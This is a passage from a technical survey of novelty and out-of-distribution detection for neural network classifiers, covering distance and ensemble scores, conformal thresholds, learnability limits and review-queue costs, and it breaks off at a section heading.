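Calling the oracle's error irreducible is a slight overstatement, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If unknown embeddings surrounded a cluster of known ones, a distance score could separate them perfectly but the oracle could not. But the dog experiment doesn't rely on the oracle, and the distance score itself failed there.

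Ambiguous known images cause further errors. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and uncertainty scores separated these from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three collections of unknown images, the top probability had an average miss rate of 66.5% at a 5% false alarm rate.

### Why ensembles, hybrids and larger models don't fix it

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement can't be the right measure, because it should disappear as the training data grow. With unlimited data, a Bayesian model would become certain of its weights, and all its predictions for an input would agree, even though unknown inputs would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian output layer on top of a fixed network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training examples, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

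This experiment is weaker evidence about deep ensembles, because their members may still disagree on unknown inputs no matter how many known inputs they have learned from. Real systems also have limited data. In the *probly* benchmark, an ensemble of ten networks trained on ImageNet still detected far unknowns better than a single network did, but it was only slightly better at detecting near unknowns.

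Hybrid scores combine embeddings with logits because each might detect unknown inputs that the other misses. Li and colleagues built a simple one by adding the normalised Mahalanobis distance and top-probability scores. It helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on species photographs or unknown ImageNet classes. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, was no more consistent. If images of a dog and a cat have the same embedding, they also have the same logits, so adding the scores can't separate them.

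Larger models help, but slowly. The top probability missed 77% of images from unknown ImageNet classes with a standard ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest network tested, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with that transformer, the oracle's error was above 5%.

Training a classifier on examples of unknown inputs helps it recognise later unknowns only if they resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknowns. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

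### How well the argument holds up

The experiments show that some unknown inputs can't be detected by any score computed from a given network's embeddings, but they can't show how common such inputs will be in a particular system. In the encrypted-traffic study, distance to a prototype caught most streams from applications the network had never seen, even though the network wasn't directly trained to recognise them as new.

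Both results make sense given what the network had to learn. A classifier that separates many similar classes needs many features, some of which will also distinguish unknown inputs, while a classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks needs very few. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes as a partial remedy.

Their argument also implies that a system that works well overall will fail on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. In the astronomy test, the unknown classes included calcium-rich transients, explosions whose spectra resemble those of certain known supernovae. ASTRANet caught 94% of one class of unusually fast, blue explosions but only four of the ten calcium-rich spectra, even after training on other rare examples. An operator can look for such failures by holding out one of two similar known classes, such as dogs while keeping cats, and measuring the miss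 rate on that class separately.

No published reply appears to address the argument directly. The Bayesian model of Linderman and colleagues comes close to what Li and colleagues ask for, but it works from the same embeddings, so it can't recover a difference the network never learned.

### Putting scores on one scale

A Mahalanobis distance may be 40 or more, far above any mutual information that a small ensemble can produce. If a system simply added the two, distance would decide almost every case. Sasli and colleagues avoid this by replacing each score with its rank among known inputs. In its simplest form, the rank is

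$$r(x) = \frac{\text{number of calibration inputs with a lower score than } x}{\text{number of calibration inputs}}$$

Suppose an airplane's disagreement is higher than that of 60% of known calibration inputs and its distance is higher than that of 98%, giving ranks of 0.60 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.95, a system that flags an input when either rank exceeds the threshold would flag the airplane. A system that requires both ranks to exceed it would not, and neither would one that uses their average, 0.79. Ranks also discard some information, because every score above the highest calibration score gets a rank of 1, no matter how far above it is.

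The rule for combining the two scores should depend on what the operator wants to find. Flagging an input when either score is high can catch an unknown input that all the networks label the same way, but it also causes more false alarms. Flagging only when both scores are high reduces false alarms but misses any unknown input that raises only one score.

Sasli and colleagues measured the difference with four groups of scores, based on confidence, distance, density, and a mixture of signals. They set each group's threshold to flag 1% of known spectra.

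| Rule | Unknown spectra caught, of 289 |
|---|---|
| Distance group alone | 86 |
| At least one group | 106 |
| At least two groups | 78 |
| All four groups | 7 |
| Learned combination of all 16 scores | 99 |

The rule that needs only one group may flag up to 4% of known spectra, so part of its gain comes from a looser standard. The learned combination kept to 1% and caught 13 more spectra than distance alone, a useful but modest gain. The much larger rise to 238 came after the networks themselves had trained on rare spectra. None of the groups includes mutual information, so these counts are only a rough guide to pairing disagreement with distance.

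When the scores measured the same thing, averaging them worked better than flagging an input if any single score crossed its threshold. Sasli and colleagues trained the whole detector three times. On its own, each version caught about 75% of the unknown spectra at a 1% false alarm rate. Averaging the three scores raised this to 82% at the same false alarm rate. Flagging a spectrum if any version flagged it caught 84%, but raised the false alarm rate to about 3%.

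### Checking in two stages

A system can also use one score to find the clearest unknown inputs and a different test for the rest. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this for traffic on industrial control networks in *Known Meets Unknown*. Their system makes seven or nine copies of a trained network, adds random noise to the copies' weights, and measures how far their average prediction is from the original network's. Inputs that this test marks as unknown become training examples for a second detector, which compares the features of known and unknown inputs. A decision tree then checks the remaining cases.

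On one dataset, the noise test alone handled 73.0% of inputs correctly, meaning it labelled a known input correctly or rejected an unknown one. Adding the feature-based detector raised this to 93.4%, and then adding the decision tree raised it to 95.3%. On another dataset, the noise test alone reached 99.65%, and the later stages added almost nothing.

Unknown inputs moved *less* than known ones under this noise, whereas an ensemble relies on unknown inputs producing more variation. An operator who assumed that more variation meant less familiar would have flagged the wrong inputs. Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold using validation data with the same unknown classes as the test, which would have shown them that unknown inputs moved less. An operator who hasn't yet seen an unknown input has no such data, so the reported gains are probably larger than that operator would get.

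### Comparing the prototype's class with the classifier's class

The nearest prototype suggests a class, and so does the network's output layer. If the two differ, the input may be unknown. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, turned this idea into a score for animal photographs. They first convert the distance $d_c$ to each prototype into a probability:

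$$v_c = \frac{e^{1/d_c}}{\sum_j e^{1/d_j}}$$

Distances of 0.2 and 1 give the nearer class a probability of 98%. If both distances are ten times as large, it gets only 60%, so an input far from every prototype has nearly even probabilities. The method then compares $v$ with the classifier's softmax probabilities $p$. Written so that a higher value means less familiar, the score is

$$s = 1 - \big(1-\mathrm{JS}(v,p)\big)\left(1-\frac{H(v)}{\log_2 K}\right)\left(1-\frac{H(p)}{\log_2 K}\right)$$

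JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and at most 1. $H$ is entropy measured with base-2 logarithms, and $K$ is the number of classes. If the prototypes and the classifier both give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the novelty score is 0.72. If the prototypes reverse those figures, it rises to 0.87. If both are evenly split, it is 1, the highest possible value. The score therefore also flags a blurred photograph of a known animal that leaves both evenly split, and it is higher for that photograph than for an image on which the prototypes and the classifier disagree.

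The test used one classifier for African animals and another for Swedish ones. The unknown animals in both cases were mostly African species, such as zebras and giraffes, so they were probably more similar to the species the African classifier knew than to those the Swedish classifier knew.

| Score | AUROC, African classifier | AUROC, Swedish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.931 | 0.912 |
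| Agreement between prototypes and classifier | 0.934 | 0.954 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.943 |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 0.978 |
| PostMax | 0.942 | 0.806 |

Agreement improved on the top probability by 0.041 for the Swedish classifier but by only 0.003 for the African one. Another figure in the paper puts the Swedish gain slightly lower. Huo and colleagues value Agreement mainly for its consistency, since PostMax and NNGuide each scored best on one test and did worse on the other. ViM was just as consistent, so the results support combining embeddings with logits more than they support Agreement's particular formula.

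### Unfamiliar images and wrong diagnoses

A hospital may want reviewers to see unfamiliar images, wrong diagnoses, or both. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, showed that the best score for one purpose can be poor for the other. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with rulers or annotations. The table gives a ResNet-18's AUROCs for separating images with these additions from those without ("unfamiliar") and wrong diagnoses from correct ones ("wrong").

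| Score | Skin, unfamiliar | Skin, wrong | Breast, unfamiliar | Breast, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Top probability, deep ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mutual information, dropout | 0.495 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Distance was much better than confidence at finding unfamiliar images, but worse at finding wrong diagnoses. Disagreement behaved like confidence and was close to chance at finding the rulers. The rulers could make the network more confident, perhaps because they resembled patterns it had learned to associate with a diagnosis.

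These images still showed known conditions, so the experiment tests known classes that look different, not new classes. If the only aim is to find new diseases, each image that distance flags because of a ruler is a false alarm. Still, distance seems to work better on medical images more broadly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark of 14 medical datasets, in which embedding-based scores beat probability-based scores in most tests.

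Anthony and Kamnitsas also applied the two scores in sequence, removing images with a large distance and then those with low confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on a ruler or annotation, but the system had to set aside more images. Filtering by distance alone could leave diagnoses that were less accurate than the original set.

ASTRANet treats novelty and classifier uncertainty as separate reasons for review. It raises an alert if the novelty score is high, however confident the classifier is. If the novelty score is low but the classifier is unsure, it sends the case to a person to check the label, and it accepts the rest. On known spectra, the classifier's top probability detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.830 for the novelty score and 0.806 for mutual information.

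Setting aside the least confident 10% of known spectra raised accuracy on the rest from 86.6% to 91.2%. Of the spectra set aside, 72% had novelty scores too low to trigger an alert, so a queue sorted by novelty alone would have left most of them unchecked. A hospital with time for 50 reviews a day therefore has to decide how to divide them between doubtful labels and unfamiliar images, and should tell the reviewer which reason applies to each case.

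## Choosing a threshold before deployment

A novelty score needs a threshold before it can trigger a review, and the developer usually has to choose one before any unknown inputs have arrived. A hospital may have thousands of labelled scans of the diseases its classifier was trained on, but none of a disease that appears later. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, point out that known inputs are enough to set a false alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against misses would also require examples of unknown inputs.

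### The quantile rule

The simplest method uses the calibration set, the known inputs that the developer kept out of training. The developer computes their novelty scores and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the scores lies above it. For a 5% false alarm rate with 1,000 calibration inputs, the threshold goes between the 950th and 951st scores in ascending order. Training examples are unsuitable because the network has fitted them closely, so they usually get lower novelty scores than new inputs from the same classes. A threshold based on them would be too low and would flag more than 5% of new inputs from known classes.

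The 5% figure comes from how researchers report results. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, measured misses at 5% false alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers typically fix the true positive rate at 95%, and sometimes at 80%. A shared figure makes detectors easier to compare, but it doesn't account for the burden of a review or the harm from a miss. At 5%, a clinic with 100 known scans a day gets 5 false alarms, while a camera network with 100,000 known images a day gets 5,000. Some papers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown inputs, but an operator can't do this without having unknown inputs.

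The choice of threshold rule can matter as much as the choice of detector. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander that developed a fault partway through each run. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, used the highest score in its calibration data as its threshold. It took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 0.839 and a threshold at a high percentile took 49 steps. The first detector ranked faulty behaviour above normal behaviour more reliably, but its threshold was so high that it often raised the alarm too late or not at all.

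### Conformal p-values

The quantile rule treats the calibration scores as if they were the scores of all known inputs, when they are only a sample. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version that accounts for this. With $n$ calibration inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a novelty score $s$, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs with } s(x_i) \ge s(x)}{n+1}$$

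A small p-value means that few known inputs look as unfamiliar as the new one. To aim for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the system flags every input with $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, it flags an input when no more than 9 calibration scores equal or exceed the input's score, because $(1+9)/1000 = 0.01$.

The added 1 counts the new input. If that input is from a known class, it brings the group to 1,000 inputs, each equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of being among the 10 highest is therefore 10 in 1,000, regardless of the shape of the score distribution or how poor the detector is.

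This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have collected. A developer has only one, and it may contain unusually many or unusually few high scores. If the scores are continuous, the real false alarm rate follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{false alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

For 999 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the real rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 7% of developers would end up with a real rate above 1.5%. The relative spread is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a strict target needs more calibration data than a loose one to achieve the same relative spread. With the same 999 inputs and a 5% target, the standard deviation is 0.69 points, or 14% of the target, compared with 31%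 for the 1% target.

A developer who wants more certainty can have the system flag an input only when at most 5 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high. The same distribution then gives about a 93% chance that the real rate is below 1%. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability, they are valid at every target at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a probability of 90%, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Either safeguard raises the threshold, which lets more unknown inputs through.

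Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the share of false alarms among the inputs flagged in a batch. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values in the batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. On average over calibration sets, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged inputs are known ones. The procedure suits a search for something that occurs repeatedly in a batch. For a batch of 1,000 scans, a 10% target and 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags either no scans or at least ten. If only one scan shows a new disease and the rest look ordinary, it flags none.

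All of these results assume that new known inputs resemble the calibration set. *ConfHit* (2026) states the condition as exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new input together would not change the probability of the data. A hospital's new scanner can break this condition and push the false alarm rate far above its target. The beta distribution also understates how far the real rate may be from 1% if 999 calibration scans come from only 50 patients, because they contain much less information than scans from 999 patients. Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to some kinds of covariate shift, but a threshold can still become outdated as the inputs change.

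### One threshold or one per class

A 5% false alarm rate over all known inputs may be an average of very different rates for individual classes. Suppose 90% of a clinic's known scans show a common disease and 10% show a rare one that varies more from patient to patient. Suppose also that the distances to each class's prototype follow a normal distribution.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
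| Average distance | 10 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| False alarm rate with one threshold at 12.4 | 0.8% | 42% |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms within the class | 11.6 | 15.3 |

A single threshold of 12.4 flags the intended 5% of all known scans. But about 85% of those false alarms are cases of the rare disease, and reviewers see almost half of all its cases. That may be acceptable if the classifier is often wrong about the rare disease, but reviewing these cases takes time meant for finding new diseases.

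Separate thresholds even out the false alarms and also change which unknown inputs the system catches. The class threshold of 11.6 flags an unknown scan at a distance of 12 from the common disease, but the single threshold misses it. The single threshold flags an unknown scan at a distance of 14 from the rare disease, but the class threshold of 15.3 misses it. Whether separate thresholds catch more unknown inputs overall therefore depends on which known classes those inputs resemble.

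The true class of a new input is unknown, so the system has to use the threshold for the class that the classifier predicts. The developer should group the calibration inputs by predicted class too. The ranking argument then holds within each group, because the calibration inputs and the new inputs include the same kinds of classification mistakes.

Small classes are the main obstacle to choosing a threshold. A conformal p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a class needs at least 19 calibration inputs before the system can flag anything at a 5% target, and at least 99 at a 1% target. With exactly 19, the system flags only inputs that score higher than all of them. The real false alarm rate for that class averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

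Developers often avoid this shortage by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. A common rule sets the threshold for class $c$ three standard deviations above the mean:

$$\tau_c = \mu_c + 3\sigma_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the class's calibration scores. If the scores are normally distributed, only 0.13% of known inputs exceed this threshold. The conformal rule would need about 740 examples of the class to set a limit this strict, but estimating a mean and standard deviation takes far fewer. *DetectViT* (2026), which detects images that contain an attacker's hidden trigger, applies the three-deviation rule to two scores and reports that 64 or 128 clean images are enough. Its developers checked that the scores of clean images were approximately normal.

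Distances often have a long tail of high values, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean then gives more false alarms than expected. An exponential distribution has 1.8% of its values above that threshold, about 14 times as many as a normal distribution, and other distributions can have up to 10%. OpenMax addresses the same problem by fitting a Weibull distribution to only the largest distances in each class.

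A compromise is to subtract the class mean from each distance, divide by the class's standard deviation, and apply the quantile rule to the pooled results. In the example with two diseases, this gives both a false alarm rate of 5%. It requires only two estimates per class and doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed, though it assumes that the classes have similarly shaped distributions.

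### Dividing the allowance between two triggers

A system that sends an input to review when either disagreement or distance is too high can raise a false alarm on a known input through either score. If each threshold is set to flag 5% of known inputs, the combined false-alarm rate depends on how often the two scores flag the same inputs.

| Relation between the two scores | Flag if either is high | Flag only if both are high |
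|---|---|---|
| They flag the same known inputs | 5% | 5% |
| They are independent | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| They never flag the same known input | 10% | 0% |

If two independent scores each falsely flag 5% of known inputs, then 9.75% of known inputs will be flagged by at least one score, because $1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.0975$. A developer who expects to review 5% of known inputs but lets either score trigger a review may therefore send reviewers almost twice as many as planned.

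The simplest correction is to divide the allowance between the two triggers. Two thresholds set at 2.5% each will together flag at most 5% of known inputs, however the scores are related. The split can be uneven. If distance detected more unknown inputs than disagreement in the developer's tests, distance might get 4% and disagreement 1%.

Splitting the allowance wastes part of it when the scores overlap. If both scores always flag the same known inputs, two thresholds at 2.5% flag only 2.5% in total, and the system could have used a lower threshold and caught more unknown inputs. Bomatter and colleagues avoid this by measuring the overlap instead of assuming it:

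1. They divide the calibration set into two parts.
2. They use one part to convert each score into a rank between 0 and 1.
3. They take the higher of an input's two ranks as its combined score.
4. They use the other part to find the threshold that gives the target false alarm rate for the combined score.

For a 5% target, the threshold on the combined score is 0.95 if the two scores always agree and about 0.975 if they are independent. The calibration data determine where it should lie between these values.

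Bomatter and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with two statistics from a generative model, and the actual false alarm rate closely followed the target. A correction that assumes independence was only slightly too strict for that pair, but much too strict for another pair whose statistics measured nearly the same thing. Disagreement and distance probably fall between these cases, since an unusual photograph may raise both.

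They also proved a limit on the error, but it is loose. With 10,000 calibration inputs and a target false alarm rate of 5%, it guarantees with 90% confidence only that the actual rate won't exceed about 14%. A developer can get a tighter guarantee by computing conformal p-values for the combined score from the part of the data used in the last step. The ranks are already fixed before that step, so the combined score is an ordinary novelty score, and its false alarm rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets.

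### Why none of these rules limits misses

All of these thresholds depend only on the scores of known inputs, but the miss rate also depends on the scores of unknown inputs, which can be anywhere. To see how much this matters, suppose that known and unknown inputs both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation but different averages.

| How far the unknown average is above the known one | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | Miss rate at 1% false alarms |
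|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 95% | 99% |
| 1 standard deviation | 74% | 91% |
| 2 standard deviations | 36% | 63% |
| 3 standard deviations | 9% | 25% |

The calibration set would be the same in every row, so the developer could not use it to calculate which row applies. ODIN's miss rate at a single threshold varied just as widely between collections of real images. Bomatter and colleagues had to assume a specific mathematical relation between the known and unknown images to derive a miss rate for their detector.

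More known data won't necessarily solve this. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a method trained only on known inputs can learn to detect unknown ones. They call detection learnable if a single method, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

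"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the detection of unknown inputs isn't learnable if they overlap with known ones. For example, a region of the embedding space might contain 30% of the known inputs and 60% of the unknown ones. If a share $\pi$ of all incoming inputs is unknown, flagging the region causes errors on $0.3(1-\pi)$ of the inputs, and accepting it causes errors on $0.6\pi$. Flagging is therefore better only when $\pi$ is above one third. Because the training data contain only known inputs, they can't be used to estimate $\pi$ or the 60%, so no method can make the right choice in every case.

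Fang and colleagues found that detection can be unlearnable even when the known and unknown classes do not overlap, because any finite set of known examples leaves gaps where an unknown class might lie. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a nearest-neighbour detector can learn to detect far unknowns, which are at least a fixed distance from every known input. They left the case of near unknowns open because these may overlap with the known classes. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC. AUROC depends on neither the base rate nor the threshold, so choosing the threshold better would not remove the difficulty.

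Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even under a weaker definition that lets the number of examples needed vary between problems. They also described a detector that accepts any input within a distance $\tau$ of a training example and flags everything else. It works if every unknown input is more than $\tau$ from every possible known one.

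Suppose that known inputs lie between 0 and 10 on a line, that $\tau$ is 2, and that the training examples are at 1, 4 and 9. The detector accepts everything from −1 to 6 and from 7 to 11. Under the assumption, unknown inputs lie below −2 or above 12, so the detector never accepts one. It raises a false alarm on a known input at 6.5, but more training examples will close that gap.

An operator would have to know $\tau$ to use this detector, but can't measure it without unknown inputs. The theorems also concern the worst case, so they don't imply a high miss rate for any particular system. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the most general theorems don't assume.

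### Known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones

When developers have no unknown inputs, they commonly hold out some known classes as stand-ins. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this method to choose detector settings. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 networks, leaving out between one and five classes, with ten random selections for each number. They then applied the settings that worked best on average to the network trained on all ten classes.

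The table compares these settings with settings tuned on real unknown images supplied by the OpenOOD benchmark. The PLF detector reshapes the network's features using seven adjustable parameters, while the nearest-neighbour detector has one. Each cell gives the AUROC after tuning on the supplied images, followed by the AUROC after tuning on held-out classes.

| Detector and known classes | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
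|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10 | 0.906, 0.905 | 0.930, 0.928 |
| PLF, CIFAR-10 | 0.897, 0.868 | 0.927, 0.906 |
| Nearest neighbours, ImageNet | 0.711, 0.715 | 0.902, 0.899 |
| PLF, ImageNet | 0.768, 0.781 | 0.953, 0.919 |

Held-out classes were nearly as good as the supplied images for the nearest-neighbour detector, and somewhat worse for PLF in three of four cases. For CIFAR-10, the comparison favours the supplied images because they came from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the test collections. Held-out classes are therefore a reasonable way to choose settings, but AUROC results can't show whether the miss rate on held-out classes will match the miss rate on real unknown inputs.

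Artificial stand-ins for unknown images are less dependable than held-out classes, because a detector can learn to recognise noise without getting better at recognising unfamiliar classes. *Catalyst* (2026) tunes one of its settings by adding random noise to known images and treating the results as unknown. Mondal and colleagues tested images of pure noise as stand-ins, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. A detector with three adjustable parameters had an AUROC of 0.611 when tuned on noise and 0.774 when tuned on held-out classes.

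Even real images from other collections may make a detector look better than it is. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) set each detector's threshold on one collection of unknown images and tested it on another. Across 308 combinations of known, stand-in and test data per method, it found that the usual tests, which use the same unknown collection for both steps, were too optimistic. ODIN's developers had reported that settings tuned on one collection worked about equally well on others. The two findings are compatible because ODIN has only two settings to tune besides its threshold, and a method with more to tune can fit its stand-ins more closely.

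Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested more directly whether misses carry over from one dataset to another. They used CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for unknown inputs to set thresholds for two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, then measured the misses on three other datasets.

| Detector | False alarms | Misses, Tiny ImageNet | Misses, LSUN scenes | Misses, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
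| SNGP | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Their thresholds appear to be the ones at which the false alarm rate equals the miss rate on CIFAR-100. If so, the expected miss rate, based on the stand-ins, was about 20% for ODIN and 16% for SNGP. ODIN's actual miss rate on house numbers was close to this, but the rates in the other five cases were far lower. CIFAR-100 is a demanding stand-in because it closely resembles CIFAR-10. Using it to set the thresholds kept misses low on most collections but caused almost one known image in five to be flagged.

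Some developers use misclassified known inputs as stand-ins for unknown ones, which requires no retraining. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the best threshold for separating wrong labels from correct ones was always stricter than the best threshold for detecting unknown images, so it gave more false alarms but fewer misses. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) sets its threshold in a similar way for a system that predicts weld quality.

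Setting the threshold from misclassified examples makes sense for confidence scores, which tend to fall for both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, but it is riskier for distance. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's test on breast ultrasound, Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar images but hardly any wrong diagnoses, so the distances of misdiagnosed scans would have been of little use for setting the threshold.

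When a developer estimates miss rates from held-out classes, the results for individual classes are more informative than their average. With ten known classes, the developer can leave out each in turn to get ten miss rates. If the next new class were a random draw from the same pool, its miss rate would have about a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten, by the ranking argument that justifies conformal p-values. New classes are seldom random draws, though. For example, a disease may be missing from the list because it looks almost identical to a known one and nobody had yet told them apart.

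## False alarms, missed unknowns and the size of the review queue

A threshold fixes the share of known inputs that the system flags, but the number of cases in the queue also depends on how many inputs arrive. For example, a system might receive 100,000 inputs a day, 100 of them unknown, for a base rate of 0.1%. In this example, novelty scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for known inputs, a mean of 2 for unknown inputs and a standard deviation of 1 for both, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. Each review takes five minutes.

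| False alarm rate | Threshold | False alarms a day | Unknowns found, of 100 | Share of flagged inputs that are unknown | Reviewing hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4,995 | 64 | 1.3% | 422 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 999 | 37 | 3.6% | 86 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 100 | 14 | 12% | 9.5 |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewing the queue would take 53 people working eight hours a day. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to two people, but the system would miss 86 of the 100 unknown inputs.

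As the allowed false-alarm rate rises, each additional unknown input takes more reviews to find. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% finds 23 more unknowns, at about 39 extra reviews each. Raising it from 1% to 5% finds another 27, at about 150 extra reviews each.

### Why most flagged inputs are known

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $\alpha$ for the false alarm rate and $\beta$ for the miss rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flagged inputs that are unknown is

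$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

With a base rate of 0.1%, there are 999 known inputs for every unknown one, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are unknowns. Among 100,000 inputs, a detector that caught all 100 unknowns with a 5% false alarm rate would also flag 4,995 known inputs, and only about 2% of the review queue would be unknown.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such a detector, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for software that searches computer logs for intrusions. He assumed a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

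Under these assumptions, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. If it caught every intrusion but had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does.

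His frequencies were plausible guesses, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. A queue that is 96% false alarms may still be worth reviewing if a miss does enough harm. In the example with 100,000 inputs, reducing false alarms to half of the queue would require a threshold of about 4.2, at which the system finds only one or two unknowns a day and misses the rest.

### How much a miss has to cost

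Let $r$ be the cost of one review and $m$ the cost of missing an unknown input. Assume for now that reviewers always recognise an unknown input when they see one. If an input with score $s$ has a probability $p$ of being unknown, flagging it costs $r$, and leaving it alone costs $pm$ on average. Flagging is cheaper when $pm > r$, which is the same as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{r}{m-r}$$

provided that a miss costs more than a review. The probability $p$ depends on the base rate and on how common the score is in each group. Let $u(s)$ and $k(s)$ be the densities of the score among unknown and known inputs. Bayes' theorem gives

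$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{u(s)}{k(s)}$$

and combining the two lines gives the cost rule. Flag the input when

$$\frac{u(s)}{k(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,r}{\pi\,(m-r)}$$

In the example, the ratio of the two normal densities is $e^{2s-2}$, so the threshold is

$$s = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,r}{\pi\,(m-r)}$$

If a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, the fraction is 999/99, or 10.1, and the threshold is 2.16. Both fall to 1 if a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews.

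| Cost of a miss | Threshold | False alarms a day | Unknowns found, of 100 | Reviewing hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews | 2.16 | 1,553 | 44 | 133 |
| 1,000 reviews | 1.00 | 15,850 | 84 | 1,328 |

A rough estimate of how many reviews a miss is worth is usually good enough. If a miss counts as 100 reviews, the combined total of reviews and misses is equivalent to about 7,200 reviews a day at the best threshold and about 7,300 at a 1% false alarm rate. Large errors matter more, since the total rises to about 8,700 at a 5% false alarm rate, because of needless reviews, and also at 0.1%, because of misses.

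The base rate of unknowns affects the threshold as strongly as the weight given to a miss does. With a miss counted as equal to 100 reviews, the threshold would be 1 if unknowns made up 1% of inputs instead of 0.1%, and 3.3 if they made up 0.01%. A threshold set only to give a certain false alarm rate, as in the conformal method, would be the same at all three base rates.

Operators seldom know the base rate or how unknown inputs will score, and many would hesitate to say how many reviews a missed disease is equivalent to. They can still use the rule to check a threshold they already have. In the example, setting the threshold for 5% false alarms amounts to counting one miss as equal to 276 reviews, or 23 hours of work. The equivalent is 71 reviews at 1% false alarms, and 16 reviews, or 80 minutes, at 0.1%. A 0.1% false alarm rate is therefore too low for a hospital that would spend more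 than 80 minutes of a reviewer's time to catch one case of a new disease.

If reviewers recognise only some of the unknown inputs they see, a review prevents less harm on average, and fewer cases are worth sending.

### What a higher rejection rate buys

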